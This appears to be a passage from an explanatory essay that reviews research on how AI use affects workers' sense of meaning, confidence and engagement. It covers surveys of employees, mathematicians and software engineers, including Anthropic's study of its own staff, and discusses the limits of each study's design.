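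The sample makes that likely. Sun and colleagues recruited through people's contacts, and 62% of the participants held management positions. Average ratings for AI collaboration, meaning, confidence and engagement all fell between 4.20 and 4.29 on 5-point scales, so hardly anyone in the study disliked either AI or their job. They also report one analysis in which creative confidence lowers engagement, yet count it as support for their prediction that confidence raises engagement. The other analyses show the expected positive link, so the minus sign may be a misprint, but it still makes the paper harder to trust.

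A similar survey of 332 Chinese accounting and finance staff gives more reason to think that the type of job matters. Ji and Wu (2026), in *From threat to strength*, found that people who used AI more saw their work as more meaningful, but the link was weaker in complex jobs. They suggest that AI relieves people in simple jobs of their dullest tasks, while people in complex jobs already find meaning in using their judgement and may feel that AI intrudes on it. This explanation would fit the finding that trained musicians lost more of their sense of ownership than beginners did. The survey has the same weakness as Sun and colleagues' study, since people with a positive outlook could give high ratings to everything.

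Wen and colleagues, by contrast, report that employees who were more dependent on AI were less engaged in their work a year later. They surveyed employees of six companies in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025. Each standard deviation of dependence at the start was associated with engagement 0.36 standard deviations lower at the end. More dependent employees also had lower self-efficacy at work at the six-month survey, which statistically accounted for about 40% of the link.

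This study has the better design, because it accounted for how engaged people had been at the start and how much they used AI. Its weakness is that it measured dependence with statements adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". Someone who uses a chatbot all day but could happily do without it would score low. The result therefore concerns people with a troubled relationship to AI, who would be unlikely to thrive at work.

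Dependence may also be a symptom of other problems at work. An employee struggling in a new role that doesn't suit them could, for that reason, lean on a chatbot, lose confidence and become less engaged. Wen and colleagues asked about confidence only once, so they can't tell whether it fell after people became dependent or had been low all along. They also didn't specify whether people should imagine working with or without AI when answering.

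Self-report can produce both sets of results. People who tend to see things positively will agree that AI is a good partner and that their work is meaningful, which creates a positive link. People who tend to worry will agree that they feel anxious without AI and disagree that they are full of energy at work, which creates a negative one. The direction of the link then depends largely on how the questions are worded. Both findings may still be real, and they are compatible, since an employee can collaborate closely with AI without becoming anxious when it is unavailable. But neither measures how much AI itself changed anyone's working life.

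Sarah Baldeo's study of 1,923 working adults in the US and Canada falls between a survey and an experiment. Participants used AI tools of their choice for ten simulated work tasks, such as planning with incomplete information. Across the tasks, 58% agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". People who took a passive approach were less confident, as in the follow-up survey by Lee and colleagues.

The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* quotes Baldeo as saying that the issue was "the degree of passive acceptance", not AI use itself. In the press release, Baldeo says that people who questioned the AI had more confidence "because of tool usage". The study can't establish either claim, because nobody assigned participants to accept or challenge the AI's output. Baldeo runs the consultancy that issued the release, ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), which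 is a reason to rely on the study's design rather than the release's interpretation, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

Recruitment is another limit. According to AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence*, participants came through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations, because the study focused on people who already used AI in their work. Since everyone did the tasks with AI, the study also can't show whether those who challenged the AI ended up more confident than they would have been without it, or only avoided a loss of confidence.

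### The parts of a job that people enjoy

Workers can hand their chores to AI only if AI is good at those chores and they get to decide what it does. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, looked at which tasks AI could take over and found a less comforting pattern. They had 202 American workers rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all, using 33 statements on topics such as freedom, happiness and whether the task seemed pointless. They then had the AI model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks from a US government database of occupations.

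The researchers used a patent-based index to identify 3,179 computer tasks that AI was likely to affect and 2,349 that it wasn't. The tasks likely to be affected, such as an art director sketching a basic layout, scored higher for needing new ideas, making people happy and leaving them free to decide how to do the work. The other tasks, such as a teacher counselling a student, scored higher for noticing other people's emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and supporting social connection.

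The differences may be small. The researchers counted any difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o's rating of a task differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on average. Two workers rating the same task also differed by about one point, and errors in both directions cancel out over thousands of tasks, unless GPT-4o's ratings are consistently wrong about which jobs are fun. When the researchers used only ratings from real workers, they found six of the seven differences again, but not the one for creativity. The evidence that AI threatens enjoyable and self-directed tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it threatens creative ones.

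An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up, even if nobody uses it that way. The art director might keep sketching layouts and let AI resize them. Much depends on who decides how AI is used, and Ranjit and colleagues observe that managers, vendors and technical teams usually make that decision. They suggest that software should let workers mark the tasks they want to do themselves, but they did not test this. They also argue that the central risk is "mass demoralization" more than mass unemployment. They rated tasks and did not track anyone's morale, so this is a warning about what could happen.

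One paper that seemed to show these costs at work is unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, written by an MIT doctoral student in 2024, reported that AI had made materials scientists far more productive but left most of them less satisfied, because it took over the work of coming up with ideas. In 2025, MIT disowned the paper and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper is therefore not evidence that AI spoils creative jobs, though some articles still cite it as proof.

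### Knowing that a machine could do it

All these surveys test for harm among people who use AI or whose jobs expose them to it. The economist Joshua Gans proposed a wider effect in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. In his model, doing a task becomes less meaningful once a machine is shown to be capable of it. The analyst could write every word of her sales report and still find it less worthwhile than she did five years ago, because she knows a chatbot could have written it.

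If Gans is right, comparing AI users with non-users would miss part of the harm, because both groups know what AI can do. The small gaps in the Finnish survey would therefore not show that the harm is small. Researchers would have to compare how people felt about a task before and after they learned that AI could do it. The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues came close to this comparison. Participants found judging slogans only very slightly less meaningful when they believed AI had written some of them, but they had no special attachment to slogans. Some of the engineering students interviewed by Tran and colleagues, who did care about coding, were demoralised by the thought of how quickly AI could do it.

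A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and this one will not hold for every activity. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, yet people still enjoy the game and take pride in winning. They play for the game itself and compare themselves with other people. Paid work is more vulnerable because part of its meaning comes from being needed. The analyst's report matters to her partly because, without it, the company would not know why sales fell.

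### Mathematicians

Mathematics is a good place to look for this effect because many mathematicians care most about finding proofs, and AI became very good at that in 2026. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so their mood may have changed since.

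The 70% figure is far higher than the one in the Finnish survey, where about 8% of employees in both 2018 and 2023 thought technology might soon replace their work. But the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. Few early-career researchers have permanent jobs, so their prospects were uncertain even before AI. Those most worried about AI may also have been the most likely to answer a survey about it.

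The 70% figure concerns careers, and a career can look worse for reasons that have nothing to do with self-worth. One student might think as highly of her ability as ever but expect universities to hire fewer mathematicians. Another might expect to find a job but no longer want it, because checking a machine's proofs sounds dull. A third might conclude that she has nothing left to contribute. All three would say they were less likely to stay, but only the third has lost confidence in her worth as a mathematician.

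More secure posts would reassure the first student but do little for the other two. The second might be happy in a part of mathematics where she still chooses the questions. Losing a career could damage the first student's self-esteem later, whatever she thinks of her ability now, because people who have spent ten years training for a profession often build their view of themselves around it. The survey is therefore strong evidence of alarm about jobs but only weak evidence of problems with self-worth.

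### Software engineers

Software engineers have used AI more heavily and for longer than most people. In the American survey of March 2026, about nine in ten people in computer occupations had used it at work, compared with just over a fifth of those in trades, transport and farming. If the costs are hard to see in other jobs because people there use AI lightly, they should be easiest to see among engineers.

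Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, studied its own staff in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025). It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. Staff said they used Claude for about 60% of their work on average and that it made them considerably more productive. Many had taken on tasks outside their usual expertise. Some worried that they were losing the deep technical skill they needed to check Claude's work, and some missed writing code. Others found that they had never much liked writing code for its own sake and cared more about what they could build with it.

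These engineers had the same tool and the same employer, so their different reactions probably come from what each of them valued about the job. That agrees with the interviews at the Danish software company, where engineers who saw themselves as craftspeople described a loss and an architect was delighted to be able to build prototypes. It would also explain why average job satisfaction can stay flat. If half of a team enjoys its work more and the other half enjoys it less, the two changes can cancel out in a survey that reports only the average.

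Anthropic's engineers chose to work for an AI company, know the tool better than almost anyone, and were answering questions from the company that sells it. All of this should make their answers more enthusiastic, so their worries about skill and craft are more believable than their reports of higher productivity. Their answers don't show how common those worries are among other programmers. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, developers reported large gains in productivity and almost no change in fulfilment, but these results are also averages.

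Engineers' tools have also changed a lot since these studies. In 2025, an engineer who used Claude for 60% of their work still made many small decisions. In late 2026, AI agents can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An engineer who sets such a task in the morning and reads the result in the afternoon is more like the analyst with her one-line prompt. That engineer may have had less say in the code than the people who told Anthropic they missed writing it.
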